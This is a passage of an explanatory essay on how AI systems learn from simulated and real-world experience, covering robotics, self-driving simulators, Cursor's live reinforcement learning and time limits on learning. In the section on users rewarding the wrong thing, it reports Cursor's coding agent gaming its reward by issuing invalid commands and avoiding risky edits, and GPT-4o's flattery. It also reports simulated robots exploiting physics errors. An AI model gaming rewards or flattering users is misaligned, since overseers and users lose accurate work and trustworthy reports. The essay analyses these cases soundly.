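Prediction error also doesn't measure how often a robot completes a task. Suppose a robot has a 0.5% chance each second of making a mistake it can't undo. It completes a one-minute task 74% of the time and a ten-minute task only 5% of the time. Getting slightly better at avoiding or undoing mistakes could greatly raise its success rate on the longer task, but might hardly change its average prediction error. In blind comparisons on real robots, Generalist found that more pretraining raised success rates, but it did not fit a law to them.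 It also found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than the number of hours.

The highest success rates come from repeated work in a fixed setting. Generalist's GEN-1 model averaged 99% on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones after about one hour of robot data per task, compared with 64% for the previous model and 19% for one without pretraining. It folded 200 boxes in a row. Generalist chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and it says other tasks did not reach 99%. No independent test of these figures appears to have been published.

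Evidence about performance in unfamiliar places is weaker. In April 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on cleaning tasks in homes that were not in its training data. The company reported that with data from about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well as one that had also trained in the test location. This suggests that training in many different homes can replace training in the home where the robot will work, at least for simple tidying, but the company was again testing its own product.

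In *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025), a group at the University of Pennsylvania tested a public version of π0, an earlier model, in its own laboratory and found that it succeeded at roughly 20% to 50% of simple tasks without further training. Later models are probably better, and more outside tests should be possible soon because Xiaomi has released its model and Nvidia plans to release GR00T 2 in December 2026.

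Changing the surroundings affects performance even in simulation. According to an AI-generated summary in Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a model pretrained on 50,000 hours of first-person video succeeded at 92% of tasks in a standard simulated test with tidy scenes and 69% when the scenes were randomised.

### Learned simulators for cars

A car is easier to simulate than a robot hand in one respect, because driving well mostly means avoiding contact with other objects. Engineers also know how a car responds to steering and braking. The difficult part is simulating how other people on the road behave.

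The simplest driving simulator replays recorded traffic, which becomes unrealistic as soon as the policy being trained does something the original driver didn't do. If the policy brakes a second earlier, the recorded car behind carries on as before and hits the policy's car. The policy would learn that braking early is dangerous, even though a real driver would have slowed down. Developers therefore train networks on traffic recordings to predict how drivers, cyclists and pedestrians respond to one another, and use these networks to control everyone else in the simulation.

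Developers can train a driving policy by combining imitation with trial and error in a simulator. The simulator starts from a recorded moment, the policy drives, the other road users react, and the program penalises collisions and other failures. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), researchers at Waymo used over 100,000 miles of recorded city driving this way. The combination led to over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone in the most difficult simulated situations. Ordinary recordings contain few near-collisions to imitate, but trial and error can produce as many as the developer wants.

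Newer simulators also generate the data that sensors would record. In February 2026, Waymo described a world model built on DeepMind's Genie 3, a network that generates interactive video. Waymo's model produces camera images and matching readings from lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and engineers can change the weather or add an unusual object with a written instruction. In October 2025, Tesla described a similar network that generates a car's camera views in response to the policy's driving. Tesla can use it to replay an old incident and see what would have happened with a new policy. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, and neither company has published enough to show how much of its policies' skill comes from simulation.

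Real driving still supplies information that a simulator can't create. A developer can simulate an elephant on the motorway, but can't learn from the simulator how often that happens or whether a real elephant would move the same way. Waymo's roughly 200 million autonomous miles would contain about 200 examples of an event that occurs once in a million miles, but only about two of an event that occurs once in 100 million. For the rarest events, the company must rely on a simulator that it can hardly check against real examples. Real driving also exposes cars to situations that nobody thought to simulate. Goldberg notes that human operators remotely help Waymo's cars in unfamiliar circumstances, and each of these cases shows a gap in the training.

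Road layouts, signs, weather and habits at junctions may differ in a new city, and a simulator trained elsewhere will tend to reproduce the old city's habits. When Waymo began work in Tokyo in 2025, local taxi drivers drove its cars manually to map the streets and record traffic. Much of the earlier training still applies, since braking distances and the shape of a pedestrian don't change between cities. Developers need the new recordings to capture the differences and to check that the simulator predicts local traffic correctly.

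### A test for other domains

Whether simulated experience can replace real experience in a field depends on whether the underlying process is known, whether developers can check the simulator against reality, and whether the simulator's errors grow when a learner exploits them.

| Domain | Known process | Checking against reality | Effect of exploiting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Exact rules | Unnecessary | No errors to exploit |
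| Walking | Good equations for the body, rough ones for the ground | Quick and fairly cheap | Usually moderate, with randomisation |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | General physics, but unknown friction, weight and softness | Slow, and different for each object | Often severe |
| City driving | Known for the car, learned for other people | Easy for common events, very slow for rare ones | Severe if simulated people are too accommodating |

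Realistic images are poor evidence that a simulator predicts how well policies will work on a real robot. A better check is to run several policies in both the simulator and the real world and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend this because developers use simulators mainly to choose between policies. If the correlation is near zero, an improvement in simulation is little evidence that the real robot will improve.

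The third question matters because training searches for high scores, and a simulator's errors can produce them. Suppose a developer tests several policies that are equally good in reality, but the simulated success rate of each is off by a random error, typically 5 percentage points. The best-looking of ten policies will appear about 8 points better than it is, and the best of 1,000 about 16 points better. RL can lead to even larger overestimates because it reinforces any favourable error it finds. Einsia AI mentions simulated robots that earn rewards by passing through solid objects, and uses a separate program to reject environments that allow this.

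A simulator that passed its checks before training may fail them afterwards, because the trained policy visits situations that the earlier recordings did not include. Developers have to test the new policy in reality, add what they find to the simulator, and train again. Each round may need only a few hours of real experience, but developers can't collect it until they have trained the policy.

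## Learning from use after release

People already use AI systems for real work, so a released system could collect real-world experience at little extra cost. The autocomplete feature of Cursor, a code editor, handles over 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Most language models learn nothing lasting from such work because their developers fix the parameters before release and change them only with the next version, often months later.

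### The argument for an era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should keep learning from what they do, and that such learning will become the main source of AI progress. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. Their essay reports no new experiments.

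Silver and Sutton start from the limits of imitation. A system that imitates people can become competent at many human tasks, but it can't copy a theorem nobody has proved yet. They add that the most useful human data in mathematics, coding and science will soon run out, and that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they offer no measurements of the slowdown. Scaling laws support the milder claim that adding more ordinary text now lowers the loss very little.

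A developer could generate more data with a fixed program, but Silver and Sutton expect a strong learner to run out of things to learn from it. Data from the learner's own attempts improves as the learner does. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more using a program that checks proofs. But a proof checker is as exact as the rules of chess, so AlphaProof's success is weak evidence about fields where answers have to be tested in the real world.

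Silver and Sutton want future systems to learn from long streams of experience. Today, little carries over from one conversation to the next. A health assistant could instead follow someone's sleep and diet for months and adjust its advice based on what worked. Such systems would also take actions such as running code or operating a robotic arm in a laboratory.

In a stream like this, the reward would come from the consequences of the system's actions. A system whose cake recipes are scored by an expert reading them can never discover a recipe that is better than the expert realises, but it can if people eat the cakes and report how they tasted. For a broad goal such as "improve my fitness", Silver and Sutton propose a network that combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The user's satisfaction would then adjust that network whenever the measurements failed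 to capture what the user wanted.

Learning from consequences would also correct mistakes that a system inherits from people. A system that had learned only from the physics of 300 years ago would reason in Newtonian terms, and more practice at that reasoning would not reveal the error. To find it, the system would have to make predictions and test them by experiment. Silver and Sutton suggest that it do this with a world model that it keeps correcting.

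They expect that data from experience will eventually dwarf human data. This is plausible by volume, because Cursor alone collects billions of tokens from users' sessions for each update of its coding agent. But the model wrote many of those tokens, so their number overstates how much a model can learn from them.

The essay also concedes that people would have fewer chances to intervene in what a long-running system does, and that a system could be harder to interpret if it had moved away from human ways of thinking.

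### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men have since left their employers to pursue the idea. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Four of the six cofounders it added had worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar. The company appears to have published no research results yet.

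Sequoia's investment announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describes a system that learns without pretraining or imitation, from its own actions "in a world built to teach it". That sounds more like training in a simulator than learning from work for real users. The system would also lack the prior that pretraining supplies, and Ineffable has not explained what would replace the exact rules that AlphaZero had.

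Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in 2026. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes their goal as a system with a trillion parameters that learns continuously on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. In Sequoia's interview with them, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed accepts that this is impossible with current memory chips, which would probably use more than 20 watts just to store the parameters.

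Their reasoning differs somewhat from that of the 2025 essay. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any system in it, partly because it contains so many other people and systems. A system can therefore know the world only roughly, and must keep adjusting what it knows to the part of the world it is in. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because a program that generates data can capture only a tiny part of reality. When the interviewers pointed to self-driving companies that train mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers have to keep finding and fixing the simulator's errors, and that a system should learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

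That reply leaves much room for simulation. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of its environment in Atari games and then plans with it, so Sutton's further claim that nobody in the field has done this is too strong. Javed's narrower version, that no system plans with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend.

### How a released system can learn

The slowest method is to store records of use and add the useful ones to the training data for the next version. The developer can test the new model thoroughly and discard it if it is worse, but a mistake that users notice may remain for months.

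A quicker method is to leave the parameters unchanged and have the system write notes, such as "this customer wants invoices in euros", which the software adds to later prompts. A user can read the notes and delete a wrong one. Models can also learn facts much faster from a prompt than from fine-tuning, as in Han and McClelland's experiment. Notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Javed compares such skills to walking. People who lose the sense of where their limbs are can relearn to walk by watching their feet, but this takes two or three years of practice.

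The third method changes the parameters of a model while people are using it. Cursor has published the clearest account of this.

### Cursor's live training

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it with one key or ignores it. Jain gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

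0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model earns most by staying silent when it is less confident than that.

Cursor trains its model with a policy gradient method, which needs records of the current model's behaviour. Records from before an update come from a different model, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects fresh responses before the next update.

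Composer is Cursor's coding agent for longer tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain why they train it on live use when they already have simulated coding tasks. The simulations reproduce the computer Composer works on almost exactly, but they can't reproduce the person directing it. In each training cycle, the team turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's parameters, tests the new version for lost skills, and releases it if it passes.

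| | Tab | Composer 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each update | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Reported change | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate | Edits that stay in the code up 2.28%, dissatisfied replies down 3.13%, delay down 10.3% |

If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted Tab suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The main change was that the new model made fewer suggestions that people would have rejected. That helps someone trying to concentrate, but it doesn't show that the model became better at writing code.

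Composer's gains were measured in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one, so they are probably not due to changes in the users or their tasks. But the gains are small, and Cursor measured them itself without publishing the number of users or how many updates the gains took. For a later model, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits the improvement to more training, more complex RL environments and new learning methods. So far, live use seems to add to simulated practice rather than replace it, even in a product that gets feedback unusually quickly.

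### Forgetting

When a network learns something new, it can lose what it learned before, because many skills share the same parameters. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose a model predicts delivery times with two parameters, 30 minutes for any delivery and 10 more if it is raining. A road then starts to flood in wet weather, so deliveries in the rain take 50 minutes, and it rains for a month. Every error involves both parameters, so ordinary training raises them equally, to 35 and 15. The prediction for wet days is now correct, but the prediction for dry days has risen from 30 to 35 minutes, even though deliveries on dry days take as long as they did before.

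Cursor reduces the problem by training on large batches of feedback from thousands of people. The feedback covers many kinds of work, so training on it is less likely to erase what the model learned earlier. Developers can also mix old training examples with the new ones. Neither method suits a robot or assistant that learns from a single stream of experience as it arrives and doesn't store the data.

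Sutton and Javed's remedy is to give each parameter its own step size, which controls how far the parameter moves in response to an error. If the first parameter in the delivery model moved a ninth as far as the second, they would end at 31 and 19, and the prediction for dry days would be off by only one minute. In *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024), Degris, Javed and colleagues treat setting step sizes as a way to decide what knowledge to keep and what to discard. IDBD, an older algorithm of Sutton's, raises a parameter's step size when its recent adjustments keep going in the same direction and lowers it when they cancel out. Oak Lab extended IDBD to neural networks in its first research post. The Next Web reports that in the lab's own tests, the new version learned real patterns in noisy data better than standard training did.

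Another approach limits the damage any single experience can do. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), a study of robots that use each experience once and then discard it, examines a method by Elsayed and colleagues that keeps the step size α below

1 / (κ × max(|δ|, 1) × ‖z‖₁)

Here δ is the error in the predicted reward, z records how strongly each parameter influenced recent predictions, and κ is a constant. A larger error lowers the maximum step size, so one strange event can't overwrite much of what the robot has learned.

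Long training can make a network lose plasticity, meaning that it gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. Ordinary training uses up the variety that the network had at the start, so continual backprop, a method from Sutton's group, keeps adding units with new random parameters.

Sutton told Sequoia that forgetting is "totally curable". Javed said developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods, rather than apply them to an existing one. The two hope to have the methods working well together in the next couple of years, but no one has yet tested them in a large language model, so the cure is still a prediction. There is also no consensus on whether improved versions of current architectures could overcome the problem, according to *Что будет после AGI* (2026) (What comes after AGI), a Russian article on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind.

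### When users reward the wrong thing

A user's response is only a proxy for success. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

Composer learned subtler ways to earn reward. Cursor originally discarded attempts in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

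They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulator, because real users notice when the work isn't done. This is true of obvious failures, but users can't be expected to notice everything that matters. The team noticed the drop in edits through its own monitoring, and a programmer may happily keep code with a security flaw that nobody discovers for a year.

Silver and Sutton's cake example avoids one version of the problem, since people judge the cake rather than the recipe. Their proposal for broader goals still uses the user's satisfaction to correct the reward, so a system that learned to please the user without helping could also corrupt that correction. They expect people to catch many such errors gradually, as people do when setting goals for one another, but acknowledge that this offers no guarantee.

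### Late results and risky experiments

Composer usually gets a response from the user within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect these responses to become rarer as the model takes on longer tasks, but more informative because users will be judging finished work. For a language tutor, the result that matters may be an exam six months away, after hundreds of lessons.

Reinforcement learning traditionally handles delayed results by learning a value function, which predicts the eventual result. If a student's predicted exam score rises from 60 to 65 after a week of conversation practice, the tutoring program can reinforce that week's teaching immediately. But the program must first learn to make this prediction, and no one can tell whether the prediction is accurate until the first students take the exam.

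A developer can also divide the credit for a result among the steps that led to it. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text. A small language model succeeded in 85.9% of tasks when it learned only from the final result and in 84.6% when it learned only from scores for individual steps. Combining the two signals, in proportions that varied from step to step, raised success to 96.9%. Shuffling those proportions among the steps of an attempt lowered it to 88.5%, so it mattered which proportions each step got. These simulated attempts end quickly, and a person's health or education has many more causes to separate.

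Learning from consequences also requires trying things whose consequences are uncertain. An unwanted autocomplete suggestion briefly distracts a programmer, but unusual medical advice could injure someone. Even rare harms add up when a system is widely used. If a system handles 400 million requests a day, experiments in 1% of them, and does serious harm in one experiment in 100,000, it would do serious harm 40 times a day.

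Developers can try new behaviour in a simulator first, release it to a few users, or require a person to approve any action that can't be undone. Each of these precautions reduces what the system can learn. For example, a health assistant that only gives standard advice collects no data on whether other advice would have worked better.

### Pooling experience across copies

Software has one large advantage over people in learning from work. Each apprentice has to learn skills that others already have, whereas a developer can train the next version of a model on the combined experience of many copies working at the same time. A 40-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, which 100,000 copies would accumulate in 48 minutes.

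Pooling data from many users makes small effects detectable. Suppose 70% of a coding model's edits stay in the code, and a new version raises this by 2.28%, to 71.6%. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 13,000 edits with each version. A programmer who asks for 50 edits a day would need two years of working days to collect that many, while a popular product could do it within a day. Pooling also provides enough examples of rare situations to learn from. An event that occurs in one request in a million would turn up 400 times a day in Tab's traffic.

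The developer still has to merge what the copies learn. Cursor does this by collecting everyone's responses and making a single update, which works for skills that most users want but poorly when users want different things. If half of all companies prefer short functions and half prefer long ones, a model trained on everyone's feedback may produce a compromise that suits neither. Javed objects that a user who wants to teach a model something specific should not have to compete with 100,000 other people.

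Letting each copy learn separately avoids this, but the copies diverge. Averaging their parameters tends to work when they started from the same model and have changed little, but it can ruin skills when they have changed a lot. Any mistake or deliberately false signal in the shared model also reaches every copy at once. Much of the most specific experience belongs to companies that may refuse to share it.

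A practical compromise is to train shared parameters on skills that everyone needs and keep local knowledge in notes or in a separate version of the model. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations that would fit their work more closely. But an organisation with 50 programmers would supply far less feedback than Cursor's whole customer base, so each update would be noisier or require a longer wait for feedback.

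## When elapsed time is the limit

Copies of a program can collect experience at the same time, so collecting a lot of it need not take long. AlphaZero played its 44 million games of chess in about nine hours. But extra copies don't help when each attempt depends on the result of the last, or when every result takes years to appear.

### Rounds in sequence

As an illustration, suppose that a learner needs K rounds of experience and that each round depends on the results of the one before. An attempt lasts for a time t, and the outcome becomes known after a further delay d. Then

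elapsed time ≥ K(t + d)

The number of copies does not appear in the formula, because extra copies add experience to each round without shortening it.

| Case | Rounds (K) | Time per round (t + d) | Minimum elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour coding tasks, scored immediately | 1,000 | 1 hour | About 42 days |
| Week-long tasks, with as many training steps as DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 10,400 | 1 week | About 200 years |
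| Five-year medical trials | 3 | 5 years, plus time for analysis | Over 15 years |

R1-Zero's real attempts were written answers to short questions, so running 10,400 rounds was practical. The same method would be impractical for a task that takes a week, because that many rounds would take about 200 years.

Larger rounds can reduce K, because a learner that sees more attempts at once gets a more reliable indication of how to improve. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that this exchange roughly follows

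(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of training steps and E is the total number of examples. S_min is the fewest steps that could work with unlimited examples per step, and E_min is the fewest examples that could work with unlimited steps. Training in twice the minimum number of steps takes twice the minimum number of examples, while getting within 10% of the minimum number of steps takes 11 times the minimum number of examples. Beyond that, adding more copies barely reduces the number of steps, and only a better learning method can reduce it further.

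### Rare events

Some waits are long because the important events are rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do.

American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of a death in any one mile was F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that cars as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

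n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years, even if nobody dies. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so they would almost certainly fail the test. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require data on 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

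Money can shorten this wait by putting more cars on the road at once, because the miles don't depend on one another. From 2009 to 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, has reported that its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would cover 275 million miles in about 69 weeks.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. The company says it still can't draw a statistically significant conclusion about deaths. Its record isn't free of deaths, because it counts crashes regardless of fault. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco killed someone when it hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The miles also come from many versions of the software, whereas the calculation assumes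 that the system stays the same, so strictly speaking, every major update would restart the count.

The evidence about less extreme outcomes is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less common. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used legally required crash reports and a peer-reviewed method. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, describes an independent study that found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Evidence published since the transport writer David Zipper's article *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026) largely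 settles the question for ordinary crashes and injuries in the cities where Waymo operates, but not for deaths.

### Slow processes

Adding patients to a five-year medical trial doesn't make it finish sooner. Experiments on cells often take days or weeks, animal studies take months, and studies of long-term human health can take decades. Part of the delay d is administrative, since researchers have to get permission, recruit patients and analyse the results.

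The time spent gathering data is easy to overlook when it comes before an AI project starts. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, learned from roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists had been filling since 1971. The program seemed to solve a 50-year-old problem very quickly, and training its main network took about 11 days, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

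Each structure came from laboratory work. In the most common method, researchers purify a protein, grow crystals of it, and work out the positions of its atoms from how the crystals scatter X-rays. Max Perutz began studying haemoglobin in 1937 and needed more than 20 years to find its structure. The work later became much faster, but the archive's managers still estimate that replacing an average structure would cost about $100,000. At that price, replacing AlphaFold's training data would cost about $17 billion.

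AlphaFold may not have needed all those years of data. When Ahdritz and colleagues built OpenFold, an open copy of the program, they found that training on only 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, reduced accuracy by a fairly modest amount. The archive had about that many structures by 2000. However, the 10,000 chains were a sample from the later, more varied archive. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related ones from other species, and biologists collected most of those sequences after 2000. So a better algorithm could have come somewhat sooner, but not in 1975, when the archive held only a handful of structures. Many fields have no comparable archive today. An AI system in one of these fields could design better experiments, but would still have to wait for the results.

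### Long tasks

A task can also take a long time simply because it involves a lot of work. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made this a central part of her forecast of when AI would transform the world. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, introduced the effective horizon length, which is how much experience a learner needs, on average, to tell whether a small change to its parameters made it better or worse. In simplified form, her estimate of training compute was

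training compute = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, and N is the number of samples the model needs. Suppose F is 10¹⁶ and N is 10¹³. Training takes 10²⁹ FLOP with a horizon of one second, 3.6 × 10³² with a horizon of one hour, and about 3 × 10³⁶ with a horizon of one year. Cotra was very uncertain about H and considered values from about a second to decades. Her choice of values greatly affected her forecast, because multiplying H by 1,000 multiplies training compute by 1,000.

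The effective horizon length can be much shorter than the task. In pretraining, a language model gets feedback on every token, so its horizon is a second or less even when it reads a novel that took years to write. A learner that gets feedback only at the end of a year-long project has a horizon of at least a year, and probably more, because the result of one project depends partly on luck. The lower bound given earlier for reinforcement learning also grows with the number of future steps that matter.

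Models can do much longer tasks than they could in 2020. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave an estimate of about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, over 270 times as long, though it considers its tests unreliable beyond 16 hours.

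This suggests that models did not need training on long tasks from start to finish to reach this level. Developers gave them token-by-token feedback in pretraining and then used RL, often on tasks far shorter than 16 hours. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra had already brought her median date forward from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to find training with short horizons more plausible.

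The evidence is weaker for work outside software. METR's tasks have clear goals, and a program can usually check the result, while a manager may not know for years whether a reorganisation worked. The early arrival of capable models is also not evidence about horizons by itself, because a forecast with the right value of H would still be too late if it underestimated the growth of effective compute, which combines spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis concluding that Cotra made this mistake.

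### Does the world set a speed limit?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve at useful work. They say that methods, such as a new kind of neural network, can advance quickly, but applications, such as a reliable robotaxi, need feedback from use.

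Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Better cars could drive in more places, which produced better data, which led to better cars. This cycle resembles AlphaZero's self-play, but it took over two decades instead of hours. Narayanan and Kapoor blame safety for the slow pace, because developers could expand each round of driving only a little beyond the last. They expect milder versions of the problem even in customer service or travel booking, where mistakes still cost money.

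They also doubt that systems can learn many jobs in parallel. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so a system may have to learn separately in each one, and privacy concerns limit how much companies can share. They think AI would probably have to experiment on people to gain new knowledge about medicine or economic policy, and that societies would not and should not allow such experiments to grow rapidly.

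The driving example probably overstates the effect of safety. During those two decades, researchers also developed modern neural networks, and sensors and chips became far better. A team in 2005 could not have built today's self-driving cars even if it had been free to crash as often as it liked. But safety requirements can still make elapsed time the limit. If developers can expand a fleet tenfold only after a year of safe operation, going from 10 cars to 10,000 takes three years, even if the software could have learned what it needed from 10,000 cars in a month.

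Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts many of the same limits but draws a more optimistic conclusion. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists what would still hold them back:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
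- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Greater intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- *Complexity.* Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
- *People.* Laws, habits and ethics rule out some experiments and delay others.
- *Physical laws.* Computation, for example, requires a minimum amount of energy for each bit erased.

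Amodei expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around many of these limits over time, for example by replacing an animal experiment with a test on cells. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, often new tools for measuring or changing living things. He also estimates that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He points out that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. During that time, they evidently lacked an idea more than they lacked data. He also thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

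These estimates come from his own experience as a biologist, and he runs a company that sells AI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Machines of Loving Grace* thought him too cautious, and doubted that anyone could confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks. That is a fair reason not to call a limit permanent, but it doesn't show that anyone will remove it soon.

The serial model shows where a tenfold acceleration is plausible. Let w be the time researchers spend thinking and preparing before each experiment, so that the total is K(w + t + d). Suppose a laboratory project needs ten rounds, each with three months of thinking and one month of experiments, for a total of 40 months. If AI makes the thinking almost instantaneous, the project takes 10 months. If better planning also reduces the rounds to four, it takes 4 months, a tenfold improvement. Now suppose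 a medical programme needs three five-year trials, with a year of preparation before each. Instant preparation shortens the programme from 18 years to 15. To shorten it much further, researchers would have to learn the answer before the five years are over or manage with fewer trials.

### Learning the answer early

Researchers can often measure something that appears sooner than the outcome they care about. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo's cars had driven only 8.6 million miles by the end of June 2026. At Waymo's estimate of the local human rate, human drivers would have had about 56 crashes with injuries over that distance. Waymo's cars had about 7, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. Human drivers would have had only about two crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's cars had none, but cars as dangerous as human drivers would also have none about 15% of the time,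 so it would take many more miles to tell from serious crashes whether Waymo's cars are safer.

Simulation can provide another early indication. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These reconstructions don't test whether the software would cause kinds of fatal crash that people don't.

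In medicine an early indicator is called a surrogate endpoint. In cancer trials it is often whether tumours shrink or stop growing, which doctors can measure much sooner than survival. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that surrogates shorten the study of a cancer drug by about 11 months. But a surrogate can improve without any benefit to the patient. In the United States, regulators can grant accelerated approval on the basis of a surrogate and require further trials. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 such approvals for cancer drugs after more than five years and found that in 43% of cases, later trials had shown that patients lived longer or better.

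A bad surrogate can be worse than none. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular beats predicted death. In a trial of two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients who received them died, compared with 26 of 743 who received a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate. An AI system that optimised such a measure would make the error worse, much as a robot in training exploits the errors of its simulator. Developers can check a surrogate against the final outcome, but they must wait for that outcome at least once, and perhaps again for each new type of treatment.

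### Fewer and faster rounds

Researchers can reduce the number of rounds by running more experiments in each. The engineer testing plastic needed seven tests in a row to narrow a range of 100 degrees to 0.8. With 127 ovens, she could get the same answer in one round by testing evenly spaced temperatures. She would do 18 times as many tests but finish in a seventh of the time. This works because she can list all the useful experiments in advance, but in a problem with many more possibilities, the list would be far too long.

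The British RECOVERY trial of treatments for COVID-19 did something similar with patients. It tested several drugs at once, compared them with one shared group of patients receiving usual care, and recruited in over 170 hospitals. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020. By the end of June it had shown that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths, by about a third among patients on ventilators, and that hydroxychloroquine and lopinavir–ritonavir did not help. Testing the three drugs one after another would have taken much longer. But the trial measured deaths within 28 days. For a disease that progresses over ten years, the same design would have tested more drugs without producing any single result sooner.

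Choosing experiments well saves both time and money. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King et al., 2004) describes a system that worked out what genes do in yeast. After each result, the system chose the next experiment by weighing each option's cost against how well it would separate the remaining explanations. For a given level of accuracy, this cost about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The researchers had supplied a model of the yeast's chemistry that determined which explanations the system considered, and few problems start with such good prior knowledge.

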